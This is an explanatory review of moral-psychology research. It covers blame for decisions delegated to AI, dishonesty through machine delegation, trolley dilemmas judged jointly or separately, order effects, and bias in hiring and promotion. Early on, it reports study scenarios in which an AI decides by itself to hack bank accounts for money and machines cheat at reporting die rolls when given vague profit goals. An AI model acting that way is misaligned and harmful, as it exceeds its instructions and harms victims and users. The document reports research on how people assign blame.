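In an experiment by Feier and colleagues, people were significantly more generous to someone who had failed by relying on an algorithm than to someone who had failed on their own (p = 0.041). There was no significant difference when the delegate was a person. The paper concludes that machines may help people escape punishment in a way that human delegates don't, but a significant result for one kind of delegate and not the other doesn't establish that the two differ. The extra leniency was about 44 cents for algorithms and 10 cents for human delegates, and the difference between those amounts isn't significant (t ≈ 1.3).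 The failures were also honest mistakes on puzzles, so judges had little reason to suspect anyone's motives.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), by contrast, when a team's decision had a bad moral outcome, people held a human member more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if the teammate was another human. Both findings can be true, because Feier and colleagues compared delegating with doing the work oneself, while this study compared two kinds of teammate. Still, this study suggests that involving an AI won't always reduce the blame.

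The blame a user gets seems to depend heavily on the instructions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) described an AI system that steals money by hacking bank accounts. Each participant read one version of the scenario and rated both the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

| | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts** | 87 | 47 |
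| **The user tells the AI to make money, and it decides to hack** | 50 | 74 |
| **The AI decides for itself both to seek money and to hack** | 49 | 73 |

A user who asked for money without saying how to get it received about as much blame as one whose AI came up with the whole idea. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money then fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Paharia and colleagues had suggested that people may treat blame as a fixed quantity to divide among everyone involved. That would explain the drop, even though participants could give everyone a high score.

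Leniency towards the vague request makes sense if the user had no idea that the AI would commit a crime. But people may make vague requests because they want someone else to work out the dishonest part. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it.

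| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| **Reported the rolls themselves** | 95% |
| **Wrote an explicit rule for each roll** | about 75% |
| **Chose example data to train the machine** | about 50% |
| **Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"** | about 15% |

A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. People were much more willing to cheat if they could do so without explicitly telling the machine to. Paharia and colleagues think observers overlook this kind of motive. An observer who sees only that someone turned a dial towards profit may not consider that the person could have written an honest rule, or that writing a dishonest one would have been embarrassing. An experiment could test whether comparison makes observers less forgiving by showing some of them only the dial setting and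 others the dial setting next to an explicit instruction to lie. If the machine cheated by the same amount in both cases, a larger harm couldn't explain the result.

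## Moral dilemmas considered in pairs

When Merck sold its cancer drugs, it probably foresaw the price increase but may not have intended it. Philosophers have long argued about whether it is worse to intend a harm than merely to foresee it. They often test their views on *trolley problems*, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices another person. Most people would divert the trolley onto a side track where it kills one person, but they wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to stop it, though either act would save five lives.

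Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, studied what people do when they face two such cases at once:

- **Divert:** A runaway boxcar is heading for three workmen. Flipping a switch sends it down a side track, where it kills one other worker.
- **Drop:** A runaway boxcar is heading for five workmen. Flipping a switch opens a trapdoor and drops a very large worker in front of it. He dies, but his body slows the boxcar enough for the five to escape.

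A trapdoor replaces the push because physical contact is known to make an act seem worse. Both cases now involve flipping a switch.

Three principles could settle the cases. *Utilitarianism*, in its simplest form, requires saving the most lives, so people should flip the switch in both cases. The *action principle* forbids doing harm, so they should flip it in neither. The *intention principle*, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, forbids only intended harm. It allows people to divert the boxcar, because the rescue would work just as well if the side track were empty. But it forbids dropping the man, because his death is the means of saving the others.

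In joint evaluation, both emergencies happened at the same time and participants could flip only one switch. Each principle then favoured a different option:

| | Total deaths | Deaths caused by acting | Intended deaths | Principle that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drop** | 4 | 1 | 1 | Save the most lives |
| **Divert** | 6 | 1 | 0 | Do no intended harm |
| **Neither** | 8 | 0 | 0 | Do no harm |

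### Two camps

In the first experiment, 300 people recruited online saw one case or both and said what they would do. In the second, 201 people said what they would do and another 309 said what they should do.

| | Experiment 1: would | Experiment 2: would | Experiment 2: should |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate evaluation: drop** | 41% | 41% | 38% |
| **Separate evaluation: divert** | 75% | 88% | 73% |
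| **Joint evaluation: drop** | 45% | 43% | 46% |
| **Joint evaluation: divert** | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| **Joint evaluation: neither** | 37% | 34% | 36% |

Some of the fall from 75% to 18% for diverting would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind, because someone willing to flip either switch has a good reason to choose the one that saves more people. A fairer test is to look at people who would divert but not drop. The separate answers imply that they made up at least 34% of people in the first experiment, and about 46% and 35% in the two versions of the second. In joint evaluation, only about half that many chose to divert. The shortfall is statistically significant in all three cases, by a rough calculation from the published counts.

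Many people seem to abandon the distinction between intended and foreseen harm when they face both cases. Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that comparing cases makes people look for a principle they can state and defend. In earlier research, few people could state the intention principle, whereas "save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to explain. People may therefore split into those who accept both acts and those who reject both.

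Judging the dilemmas together could make individuals more consistent while dividing the group. When participants in the first experiment evaluated the cases separately, 75% would divert and 59% wouldn't drop, so a rule that allowed diverting and forbade dropping would have matched majority opinion on both. In joint evaluation, that compromise was the least popular option.

The evidence that some people reject both acts is less clear. More people refused to act when they saw both acts than when they saw only the diversion, but the increase was just short of significant in the first experiment (p = 0.051). In the second, it was significant for the "would" question (p = 0.003) but not for the "should" question (p = 0.20). Some people may also have refused because the decision was difficult or unpleasant.

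The people in joint evaluation also didn't judge each act individually, so those who chose to drop the man never said whether diverting was acceptable too. As in the studies of indirect harm, the more objectionable act had the better outcome, so comparison may simply have made people notice that five lives is more than three.

*The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment* (Lombrozo, 2009) avoided both problems. The 336 participants, mostly Berkeley undergraduates, rated how permissible it was to switch a train to a side track or push a man in front of it. Each act killed one person to save five. Participants who saw both cases read both before rating either.

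| Permissibility, from 1 to 6 | Switch | Push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate evaluation** | 4.42 | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| **Joint evaluation** | 4.20 | 2.63 | 1.57 |

Comparing the cases reduced the gap significantly, but most of it remained. Pushing involves physical contact, so people who saw both cases may have had a second reason to distinguish them. Still, people seem more willing to keep the distinction when they can rate each act than when they have to choose one option.

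Lombrozo also asked participants whether lying, stealing, torture and other acts were never permissible, permissible if they did more good than harm, or obligatory in that case. The gap shrank only among the more *consequentialist* half, who put more weight on outcomes. Their ratings of both acts moved towards the middle of the scale. The other participants, whom Lombrozo calls *deontological* because they put more weight on rules, rated the acts about the same in both modes. The evidence for this difference is modest (p < 0.05), but the difference doesn't fit well with the idea that comparison hardens both groups' views. If comparison led people to apply "do no harm" more strictly, the deontological participants should have become harsher about the switch.

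### Choosing between two wrongs

A person who thinks both acts are wrong can still think one is worse. Asking which act is better therefore shows how the person ranks them, but not whether they consider either acceptable.

In the second experiment by Barak-Corren and colleagues, people in joint evaluation also had to say what they would or should do if their first choice were unavailable. Of the 62 who had refused to act, 37 now chose to drop the man, 20 chose to divert, and the other 5 picked neither. Most of them seemed to think that if they had to kill someone, they should at least save as many people as possible, though one might expect people who object to causing harm to prefer causing it unintentionally.

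Adding these answers to everyone else's first choices gives about 65% for dropping the man and just over 30% for diverting. Fewer than half chose to drop him when they could refuse to act, so the 65% figure does not show that most people approve of dropping him. Likewise, a rater who has to pick the less harmful of two AI responses may find both unacceptable.

The third experiment left out inaction from the start. Its 330 participants either rated how moral it would be to flip the switch in one case or compared two cases and judged in which one flipping it would be more moral. In separate evaluation, diverting scored 6.04 out of 10 and dropping 5.00 (p = 0.003). In joint evaluation, the average was -0.45 (p = 0.035) on a scale from -5 (dropping is much better) to 5 (diverting is much better). This is a joint-separate reversal, although the preference for dropping was slight and the two modes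 used different response scales.

Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023), in *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, kept the scale the same. They wrote six pairs of cases in which someone kills one person. In each pair, one killing is direct and very violent but saves 100 people, while the other happens through an intervening mechanism and saves five. The 305 participants rated how right or wrong the acts were, with higher scores meaning more right.

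| | Direct killing, saves 100 | Indirect killing, saves 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate evaluation** | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| **Joint evaluation** | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Judging the cases side by side rather than alone clearly changed the gap between their ratings (t = 2.61). But the side-by-side ratings were almost tied, which is striking given the extra 95 lives at stake, so this experiment is weak evidence for a full reversal. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy et al., 2024) later reported a reversal in three studies, including one in which the same people judged the cases both ways.

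When other participants had to choose the more morally right act, they picked the direct killing in 60% of pairs. Another group saw the same pairs with one number missing and filled in how many lives saved would make the two acts equally right. For example, someone might answer that a direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as right as an indirect one that saves five, which implies that a direct killing that saves 100 is more right than the indirect one. By this measure, people favoured the direct killing in 92% of pairs.

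Both groups could compare the two acts, so the large difference must come from the kind of answer they were asked to give. Lemli and Landy later found the same pattern with medical treatments. A forced choice is only one way to measure how people rank two wrongs, and other ways can make people look much more willing to sacrifice someone.

People's choice between two options can also depend on what other options are available. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, had people choose among three options, such as rescue plans after a disaster. One was a decoy, clearly worse than one of the other two. People's choices shifted towards the option that beat the decoy, even though they didn't choose the decoy. This finding is a reason not to assume that removing an option leaves people's ranking of the others unchanged. Refusing to act isn't a decoy in this sense, though, since it is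 the best option for anyone who wants to do no harm.

### Which dilemma comes first

In Lombrozo's joint condition, people who saw the switch case first rated switching 4.59 for permissibility, while those who saw the push case first rated it 3.80. People who saw only the switch case rated it 4.42. So comparison lowered the rating of switching only for people who read the push case first, even though everyone in the joint condition read both cases before answering.

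Kelman and Kreps (2014), in *Playing with Trolleys*, also found that judgments of diverting the trolley and pushing someone converged when people saw the two cases together. People found diverting less acceptable after considering pushing. They usually treated the rule against pushing as binding, even when following it would disadvantage a relative. Their views about diverting were more flexible and could depend on who would be hurt. This may help explain why considering pushing changes judgments about diverting more than the reverse.

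In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that order effects were about as large in professional philosophers as in other people, even though many philosophers teach these cases. According to a later blog post, *How subtly do philosophers analyze* (2013), the sample included about 270 philosophers and 670 other people with at least a master's degree.

For a larger follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 philosophers and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and either a push or a trapdoor case, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switching averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from slightly good to slightly bad. The order also affected how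 many people gave both acts the same rating:

| Share who rated both acts the same | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| **Push and switch** | 24% | 45% |
| **Trapdoor and switch** | 46% | 70% |

Whether people treat the two cases consistently therefore depends heavily on which one they see first. This order effect matters when judging whether consistency is an improvement.

Philosophers again did no better than the others. Order effects were no smaller among those who called themselves experts on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion. Among 99 professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both acts the same rating when the switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They took about twice as long to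 answer, but the order affected them just as much.

The 2012 study had also suggested that order could change which principles philosophers endorse. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of those who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the push case first. He concluded that some philosophers judge the cases first and then adopt a principle to justify their judgments. The effect didn't appear in the follow-up, where the figures were 59% and 62%. But few philosophers took the follow-up under conditions close to the original, so it doesn't settle whether the effect is real.

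If comparison leads people to apply principles, those principles must influence their judgments, not just justify them afterward. Barak-Corren and colleagues argue that principles can shape a moral judgment as people form it, but they didn't ask participants for their reasons. For example, someone who recoils from dropping the man might come to see the diversion as similar, refuse both, and only then think of "do no harm" as the reason.

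### Dual-process theory

Paharia and colleagues drew on the *dual-process theory* developed by the psychologist Joshua Greene and others. In this theory, emotional reactions tend to support deontological judgments, such as that it is wrong to push the man, while controlled reasoning tends to support utilitarian ones. If comparison encourages controlled reasoning, it should make people more utilitarian.

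The forced choices fit this prediction. People were more likely to favour the act that saved more lives when they compared the two, both in the third experiment by Barak-Corren and colleagues and in the ratings by Landy and colleagues. This support is only indirect, because comparison could have made the numbers easier to judge without changing how people reason. Kahane (2015) also argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that such dilemmas reveal little or nothing about utilitarian judgment. A person can prefer saving five people to saving three without believing that everyone should always maximise the good.

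The increase in refusals to act doesn't fit the simple version of the theory. Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that deliberation can also favour a deontological rule if the rule is easy to state. Lombrozo's results also fit the theory poorly, since more reflective thinking should have made the deontological participants at least somewhat more consequentialist.

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, participants told to reflect judged pushing the man and dropping him through the trapdoor to be worse than other participants did. They were also less likely to rate the two acts in a pair the same (39% versus 54%). So reflection made people less utilitarian about these acts and more inclined to distinguish between the cases, which also counts against the idea that people drop the distinction because comparison makes them deliberate. Knowledge of the doctrine of double effect probably doesn't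 explain the result, because few non-philosophers were familiar with it and the effect of reflection didn't differ significantly between philosophers and non-philosophers.

Greene has suggested that order effects arise because the emotional reaction to pushing carries over to the switch case, while people's calculation about the switch does little to restrain their reaction to pushing. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, tested this with a case that should arouse little emotion. A toy vehicle is about to smash five teacups, and someone can save them either by diverting it towards one other cup or by throwing a cup at it. The 311 participants were less willing to approve of diverting the toy when they had just judged the throw, so strong emotion can't be necessary for an order effect.

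Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann propose instead that the first case draws attention to one chain of cause and effect, which people then look for in the second. After the push case, people focus on the path from the act to the man's death, and they can find a similar path in the switch case. After the switch case, they focus on the path from the act to the rescue, but in the push case that path runs through the man's death, so the earlier focus doesn't transfer. This explains why judgments of the switch case usually change more, but it also predicts that judging the switch case first won't change judgments of the push case. With the teacups, judging the diversion first made people more willing to approve of the throw. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants also judged the trapdoor less harshly when it came after the switch (4.3 against 4.8), so this theory is incomplete too.

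## What people want and what they think they should choose

Dual-process theory connects comparison with slower reasoning, while a related proposal from research on organisations connects it with people's sense of what they ought to choose. Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998), in *Negotiating with Yourself and Losing*, argued that people often feel torn between what they want to do and what they think they should do. O'Connor, De Dreu and colleagues (2002), in *What we want to do versus what we think we should do*, give the example of someone who knows they should avoid credit card debt but still wants to buy one more thing. On this account, a tempting "want" option does better when people judge it alone, and a "should" option does better in a comparison because people can defend it with reasons.

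Someone who sees only one option can follow a feeling without noticing what they give up. A comparison makes the loss obvious, so they need a reason to follow the feeling. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) illustrates this with two charities. People who consider each alone may feel more enthusiastic about protecting baby polar bears than about malaria research, but most would feel obliged to put human lives first if they had to choose.

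There are two versions of this explanation. Milkman and colleagues emphasise that comparing options makes people weigh costs and benefits. Hsee and colleagues emphasise that people who see only one option have more leeway to do what they feel like doing. The two versions usually predict the same choice, except when the better option is hard to justify. A person who has to defend their choice between two flats may take the larger one, even if they would be happier in the other for reasons they can't put into words.

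### Job offers and clean air

In 1994, Bazerman and four colleagues asked business students to consider hypothetical job offers. In a typical pair, one job paid the student the same salary as other new hires. The other paid more, but less than it paid the other new hires. The vast majority of students who compared the jobs preferred the higher salary. When students considered the jobs separately, more of them said they would accept the one with equal pay. The neighbour dispute produced the same pattern.

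Evaluability explains this result less well than it explains the CD changers, since business students know roughly what jobs pay. Hsee and colleagues accept this but suggest that seeing a second offer still made the salaries easier to judge. That may be right, but almost any comparison adds some information, so researchers would have to test it by asking the students how well they could judge each salary alone, as Hsee did with grades and programming experience. The want/should account explains the result more simply. Students who see only the unequal job may resent earning less than their colleagues, but those who see both jobs would find it hard to justify turning down more money.

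The account also fits a 1993 study by Julie Irwin and colleagues, in which people favoured a video recorder over cleaner air in Denver when they judged each separately, but favoured cleaner air when they compared the two. According to Hsee and colleagues, people in joint evaluation chose between them, overwhelmingly picking cleaner air, while people in separate evaluation named prices. According to Milkman and colleagues, people in joint evaluation were instead asked how much they would pay, as in separate evaluation. If people did choose, the study changed the response scale as well as the evaluation mode.

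People may also be answering a different question when they price one option than when they choose between two. Hsee and colleagues suggest that someone naming a price for clean air may think only of their own benefit, while someone choosing between clean air and a video recorder may think of everyone in Denver. A person could believe, without contradiction, that the video recorder is worth more to them and that cleaner air is worth more to the city.

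Milkman and colleagues apply the labels to a wide range of studies. In each of these, the "want" option did better in separate evaluation and the "should" option did better in joint evaluation:

| | "Want" option | "Should" option |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour dispute** | An equal split | More money, but less than the neighbour gets |
| **Job offers** | Equal pay | Higher pay, but less than colleagues get |
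| **Public and private goods** | A video recorder | Cleaner air |
| **Charities** | Protecting wildlife | Protecting human health |
| **Election** | A clean record and 1,000 new jobs | A misdemeanour conviction and 5,000 new jobs |
| **Dictionaries** | Fewer entries, like new | More entries, torn cover |

### More money as the "should" option

When the choice is between cleaner air and a video recorder, the "should" option is the public-spirited one. In the neighbour and job-offer studies, however, the "should" option is more money for the participant, and the "want" option is equal treatment. Many people would call equal treatment the moral consideration, so "should" doesn't mean "moral" here. Some of the other job offers set pay against fair procedures at the company, and treating fair procedures as a temptation would be even stranger than treating equal treatment as one.

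Milkman and colleagues call equality a "want" because it spares people the immediate displeasure of getting less than someone else. That makes sense if participants only minded getting less than others, but someone might also turn down an unequal job because they object to how the company treats people. Offering students a job that pays them *more* than other new hires could separate these motives. Students who only mind getting less would not object, while those who care about fairness might.

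The election is similarly odd, because a voter could easily think they should support the candidate with a clean record and still be tempted by the 5,000 jobs. Milkman and colleagues also report that people who evaluated the candidates separately rated how likeable each one was. But someone can like one candidate more and vote for the other without changing their mind about either.

So even if comparison reliably favours "should" options, it may not make people more ethical. In the job-offer studies, comparison made people more willing to accept unequal treatment for a higher salary.

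### Assigning the labels in advance

Hsee and colleagues find the want/should account appealing for conflicts between money and fairness, but they doubt that it can explain joint-separate reversals in general, partly because it's often hard to know beforehand which option people want and which they think they should choose. When people hire a programmer, for example, they might *want* good grades and think they *should* care about experience, or the reverse. If researchers wait for the results and then call whichever option won in joint evaluation the "should" option, no result could count against the account.

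Milkman and colleagues offer a formal definition that could help. Let W and S be two options, and let *u*ₜ be the benefit the chooser gets from an option in period *t*, where period 0 is the present. W is the "want" option and S the "should" option if

u₀(W) > u₀(S) and Σ δᵗuₜ(W) < Σ δᵗuₜ(S)

where the sums cover all future periods and δ is slightly below 1, so that later benefits count slightly less. In other words, W is better now and S is better later.

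Suppose pizza is worth 5 now and 2 later, while salad is worth 1 now and 8 later. Salad is better overall, by 9 to 7. But someone who gives later benefits only half their proper weight will value the pizza at 6 and the salad at 5. If comparing the two raises that weight above two-thirds, the person will switch to salad. The "should" option isn't correct by definition, though. If the pizza were worth 9 now, it would be better overall, by 11 to 9.

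This definition covers only the chooser's own benefits, so it fits moral choices poorly. Most of the benefit of cleaner air in Denver goes to other people. When Milkman and colleagues apply the definition to a gasoline tax, they count the cleaner air the voter will breathe and the pride the voter will feel in supporting a good cause.

Researchers also have to predict how long feelings will last. A student who takes the unequal job might resent it for a day or for as long as they work there. If the resentment lasts, equal pay could be better both now and later, so it would no longer count as a "want" option.

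A 1993 study by Hsee shows how easily the "want" and "should" labels can switch. People considered two salaries over four years, one that rose and one that fell but paid more in total. Those who saw both slightly preferred the falling salary, while those who saw only one favoured the rising salary. The falling salary must also have started higher, so it should tempt anyone impatient for money, which would make it the "want" option. But the results fit only the other reading, in which the temptation is the pleasure of getting raises and the rising salary is the "want" option.

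A better approach is to have other people assign the labels. Todd Rogers and Bazerman did this in research on delay. They asked one group either to classify policies as "want" or "should" policies, or to say how strongly people wanted to support each one and how strongly they felt they should. The "should" policies included raising gasoline prices to reduce pollution and limiting how many fish people could catch. In the main experiments, people supported these policies more if they would take effect in the distant future. Delay didn't change support for policies that people didn't widely see as "should" policies.

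This shows that researchers can assign the labels before they know the results and still predict successfully. But the predictions were about delay, and the joint-separate studies in the review don't seem to have used independent labels. A study that did would also need to show its raters the options one at a time. If raters saw both together, their "should" labels might just record which option people prefer in a comparison.

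Hsee and colleagues' other criticism is that the want/should account doesn't explain why information can make a reversal appear or disappear. Milkman and colleagues respond to the evaluability hypothesis by arguing that a torn cover or a broken plate in Hsee's examples provokes a bad feeling, which makes the undamaged item the "want" option. That works for dictionaries and dinnerware, but they don't explain why telling people the usual range of sound quality removed the reversal for CD changers. It's also hard to say whether holding more discs is more tempting than sounding better. Evaluability therefore has better experimental support as a general explanation. The want/should account is most useful where people can already judge both features, as the business students probably could.

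### Reasons and excuses

Other experiments in the review showed people the options together and changed how they thought about them. In a 1999 study by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, people chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad while trying to remember a number. Of those remembering seven digits, 63% chose the cake, compared with 42% of those remembering two. So people who see both options can still give in to temptation if they are too distracted to think about them.

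Timothy Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of reasons more directly in 1993. They let students choose between an impressionist print, which Milkman and colleagues count as the "should" option, and a humorous poster. Half of the students first had to think about why they liked or disliked each one. These students were more likely than the others to choose the print and were less satisfied with their choice later. This supports the idea that looking for reasons favours the "should" option, but also suggests that people can talk themselves into something they don't enjoy.

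Thinking about more than one decision can also give people an excuse to indulge. Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar (2007) had people choose a snack, a magazine or a film. Those who thought this was the first of several similar choices were less likely to pick something virtuous than those who thought it was the only one. Khan and Dhar argue that people felt less guilty about indulging because they expected to choose better next time.

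A charity experiment in *The Martyrdom Effect* seems to contradict the want/should account, but only when answers about how much to donate are compared with answers about which event to attend. People who considered only a five-mile charity run offered to donate more on average ($26.33) than people who considered only a charity picnic ($16.59). Of those who compared the two events, 68% preferred to attend the picnic, which is surely the more tempting one. When people considered only one event, 89% were willing to attend the picnic and 78% the run, a difference that was not significant. So people's preferences about which event to attend don't appear to have reversed.

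### Comparison as a check on emotion

In *Joint evaluation as a real-world tool for managing emotional assessments of morality*, Bazerman, Gino and colleagues (2011) argued that emotional intuitions about right and wrong can lead to ethical failures, and that joint evaluation is an effective way to manage those intuitions. In the abstract of a later talk, *The Morality of Joint versus Separate Decisions*, Bazerman described the aim as making decisions more consistent with people's long-term preferences. Taking the better-paid job could be consistent with those preferences, whether or not it is the more ethical choice.

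Lemli and Landy cite research in which people took longer over joint evaluations and relied less on feelings and more on quantities. The shift to quantities is an improvement only if people should be relying on them.

The moral experiments also support the idea that comparison corrects emotional mistakes less than they might seem to. In the indirect-harm experiments by Paharia and colleagues, comparison may have made people notice the greater harm without making them less emotional. In the trolley experiments by Barak-Corren and colleagues, comparison seems to have pushed some people towards saving more lives and others towards refusing to act. If both groups were correcting an emotional mistake, it's unclear why they moved in opposite directions.

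Some of the benefit may also come from thinking a second time. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), people reconsidered pairs of morally equivalent cases either separately again, side by side, or side by side after a prompt to check their own consistency. Repeated evaluation reduced inconsistencies in their judgments. A person who wants to check an emotional reaction might therefore benefit just from judging the same case again.

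Related research also calls for caution because Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the 2011 article, later faced allegations of data fabrication in several other papers, which she denies. A project called Many Co-Authors asked her 143 co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from, and it publishes their answers without checking them. One of their joint papers, *Nameless Plus Harmless = Blameless* (2010), reported that seemingly irrelevant factors affect how unethical people judge an act to be. Bazerman says in the project's entry on the paper that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all five studies and that he never had the raw data. He took part in a direct replication of one study, which did not confirm the original result, and wrote in February 2025 that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. Gino was not an author of the studies on the neighbour dispute, job offers,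 air quality or indirect harm, so these problems don't affect them.

The clearest evidence against the advice comes from *Overcoming the outcome bias* (2016), a paper Bazerman and Gino wrote with Sezer and Zhang. It studied people's tendency to judge others by outcomes instead of intentions. Participants evaluated someone whose fair intentions led to a bad outcome, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good outcome, or both. The researchers expected comparison to reduce the bias, but people gave *more* weight to outcomes when they judged the two side by side. According to Many Co-Authors, Sezer and Zhang, not Gino, collected and analysed all the data.

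People might reasonably disagree about whether someone with selfish intentions deserves a reward for a good result. But in one of the experiments, participants judged how valuable it would be to deal with the same people again. Intentions are a better guide to that than a result the person didn't intend, and participants who judged each person separately gave intentions more weight. In another experiment, people recommending how to divide funds among investment managers were more biased towards outcomes when they compared the managers side by side.

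Sezer and colleagues found that people in joint evaluation did better when something drew their attention to intentions before they learned the outcomes. They suggest that comparing cases had made it harder to attend to intentions. Evaluability doesn't easily explain this, because people can easily tell whether an outcome is good or bad even when they see only one.

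## Stereotypes in judgments of individuals

In the experiments by Sezer and colleagues, people who compared others side by side gave too much weight to outcomes. But when an employer is predicting how well someone will do a job, past results may be the best evidence available, and giving them more weight could reduce the influence of stereotypes. *When performance trumps gender bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2016) tested whether joint evaluation has this effect.

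### Betting on a candidate

In the first stage of the experiment, 180 American college students did a task twice. Eighty added up sets of five two-digit numbers, a task that people tend to expect men to do better. The other 100 searched for words in a grid of letters, where the stereotype favours women. The average first-round score was 10 in both tasks.

In the second stage, 554 students, 80 of whom had also done a task, acted as employers. Each saw either one candidate or a man and a woman side by side. They could choose a candidate they had seen or take a random person from the pool, and they earned $1 for each correct answer that person had given in the second round. They knew the average first-round score, the score and gender of each candidate they saw, and a few details that were the same for everyone. All the candidates had scored 9 or 10, because Bohnet and colleagues expected stereotypes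 to matter most in close calls. In each pair, one candidate had scored 10 and the other 9.

Gender was a poor guide to performance because men and women did about equally well in both tasks. Each extra sum someone solved in the first round predicted about 0.85 more in the second, so choosing a candidate who scored 9 over one who scored 10 cost an employer about 85 cents on average.

The 2012 working paper by Bohnet and colleagues gives these results for the sums when the man had the lower score:

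| Share of employers who took the candidate | Man who scored 9 | Woman who scored 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate evaluation** | 65% | 44% |
| **Joint evaluation** | 3% | 57% |

The other 40% in joint evaluation took a random person. This is a joint-separate reversal, but the evidence for the first row is weak. The main analysis covers 202 employers in separate evaluation, who judged eight kinds of candidate between them, so each percentage probably comes from about 25 people. With groups that small, a gap between 65% and 44% could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.13). In the word search, employers favoured the higher score in both modes, so there was no reversal.

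Employers in joint evaluation also had three options instead of two. An employer who would have accepted either candidate could choose only one, so the 3% doesn't show how many employers found the man acceptable.

Across both tasks, belonging to the favoured gender raised a candidate's chance of selection by about 17 percentage points in separate evaluation and 1 point in joint evaluation. One more correct answer raised it by 10 points in separate evaluation, which was not significant, and by 46 points in joint evaluation. The change in the effect of the score was very clear, but the change in the effect of gender was only borderline significant, and it was not significant when the analysis let both effects differ between the two kinds of evaluation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that comparison made people use the scores than that it made them disregard gender.

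A smaller experiment with 110 employers tested whether people simply disliked hiring women for sums or men for word searches. Each employer saw one average candidate and learned the second-round score that would determine the employer's pay. Gender made almost no difference. For the sums, 35% of employers shown a man hired him and 41% of those shown a woman hired her; for the word search, it was 55% and 56%. This suggests that gender had mattered in the main experiment because employers used it to predict performance, and that people can set a stereotype aside without seeing a second candidate if they already know how the first one performed.

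### What a second candidate adds

An employer who sees only one candidate may not know whether a score of 9 predicts a good second round. The employer can then fall back on a belief about the candidate's group, such as that men are good at arithmetic, and expect a man with a 9 to do well. An employer who sees two candidates can instead compare their scores and see that 9 is less than 10.

Everyone in this experiment had a partial standard, since they knew that the average was 10. But they didn't know how widely scores varied, so they couldn't tell whether one point below average was trivial or serious. Employers who saw both candidates could pick the better one without knowing this.

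Bohnet and colleagues also propose a more formal explanation, in which the second candidate changes what the employer believes about men and women. Suppose an employer thinks men average μ + h and women μ − h, where μ is the known overall average. The employer is unsure about h, with variance τ², and individual scores vary around their group's average with variance σ². After seeing only a woman who scored exactly μ, the employer's estimate of h falls to

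σ²h / (σ² + τ²)

After seeing her next to a man with a lower score, b, the estimate becomes

[σ²h − τ²(μ − b)] / (σ² + 2τ²)

The employer then predicts the woman's next score by combining her own score with the updated average for women. Suppose, for illustration, that μ = 10, h = 0.5, σ² = τ² = 4, and the two have equal weight.

| | Updated h | Expected average for women | Prediction for the woman who scored 10 |
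|---|---|---|---|
| **She appears alone** | 0.25 | 9.75 | 9.88 |
| **She appears next to a man who scored 9** | −0.17 | 10.17 | 10.08 |

A random person is expected to score 10, so the employer rejects her in separate evaluation but chooses her in joint evaluation. In general, the employer prefers her to a random person in joint evaluation only if τ²(μ − b) > σ²h. This condition is hard to meet because the employer has to conclude from two people that women are better at sums than men.

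The model also doesn't fit the results for the man well. His 9 counts against the belief that men are better, so in this example the employer predicts that he will score 9.38 and rejects him even when he appears alone. An employer would take him alone only if σ²h were larger than τ²(μ − b), which is the opposite of the condition for taking the woman in joint evaluation. Under the model, nobody would do both, so the shares making each choice should add up to no more than 100%. But 65% took the man alone and 57% took the woman in joint evaluation. Chance could explain the excess in groups this small, but a simpler explanation is that comparing 9 with 10 made the score hard to ignore, whatever people believed about men and women.

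### Promotion votes at six universities

There seems to be no direct replication of the hiring experiment, but a large study of real decisions found something similar for race. In *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure*, Masters-Waage, Madera and colleagues (2026) examined 1,804 promotion cases at American universities. They counted about half as joint evaluation because the department was considering more than one person for the same rank that year.

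When departments considered one candidate alone, the share of negative votes was about 10 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic candidates than for White and Asian candidates. When departments considered several together, the gap was close to zero. The gap narrowed partly because the share of negative votes for White and Asian candidates was about 3 to 4 points higher in joint evaluation.

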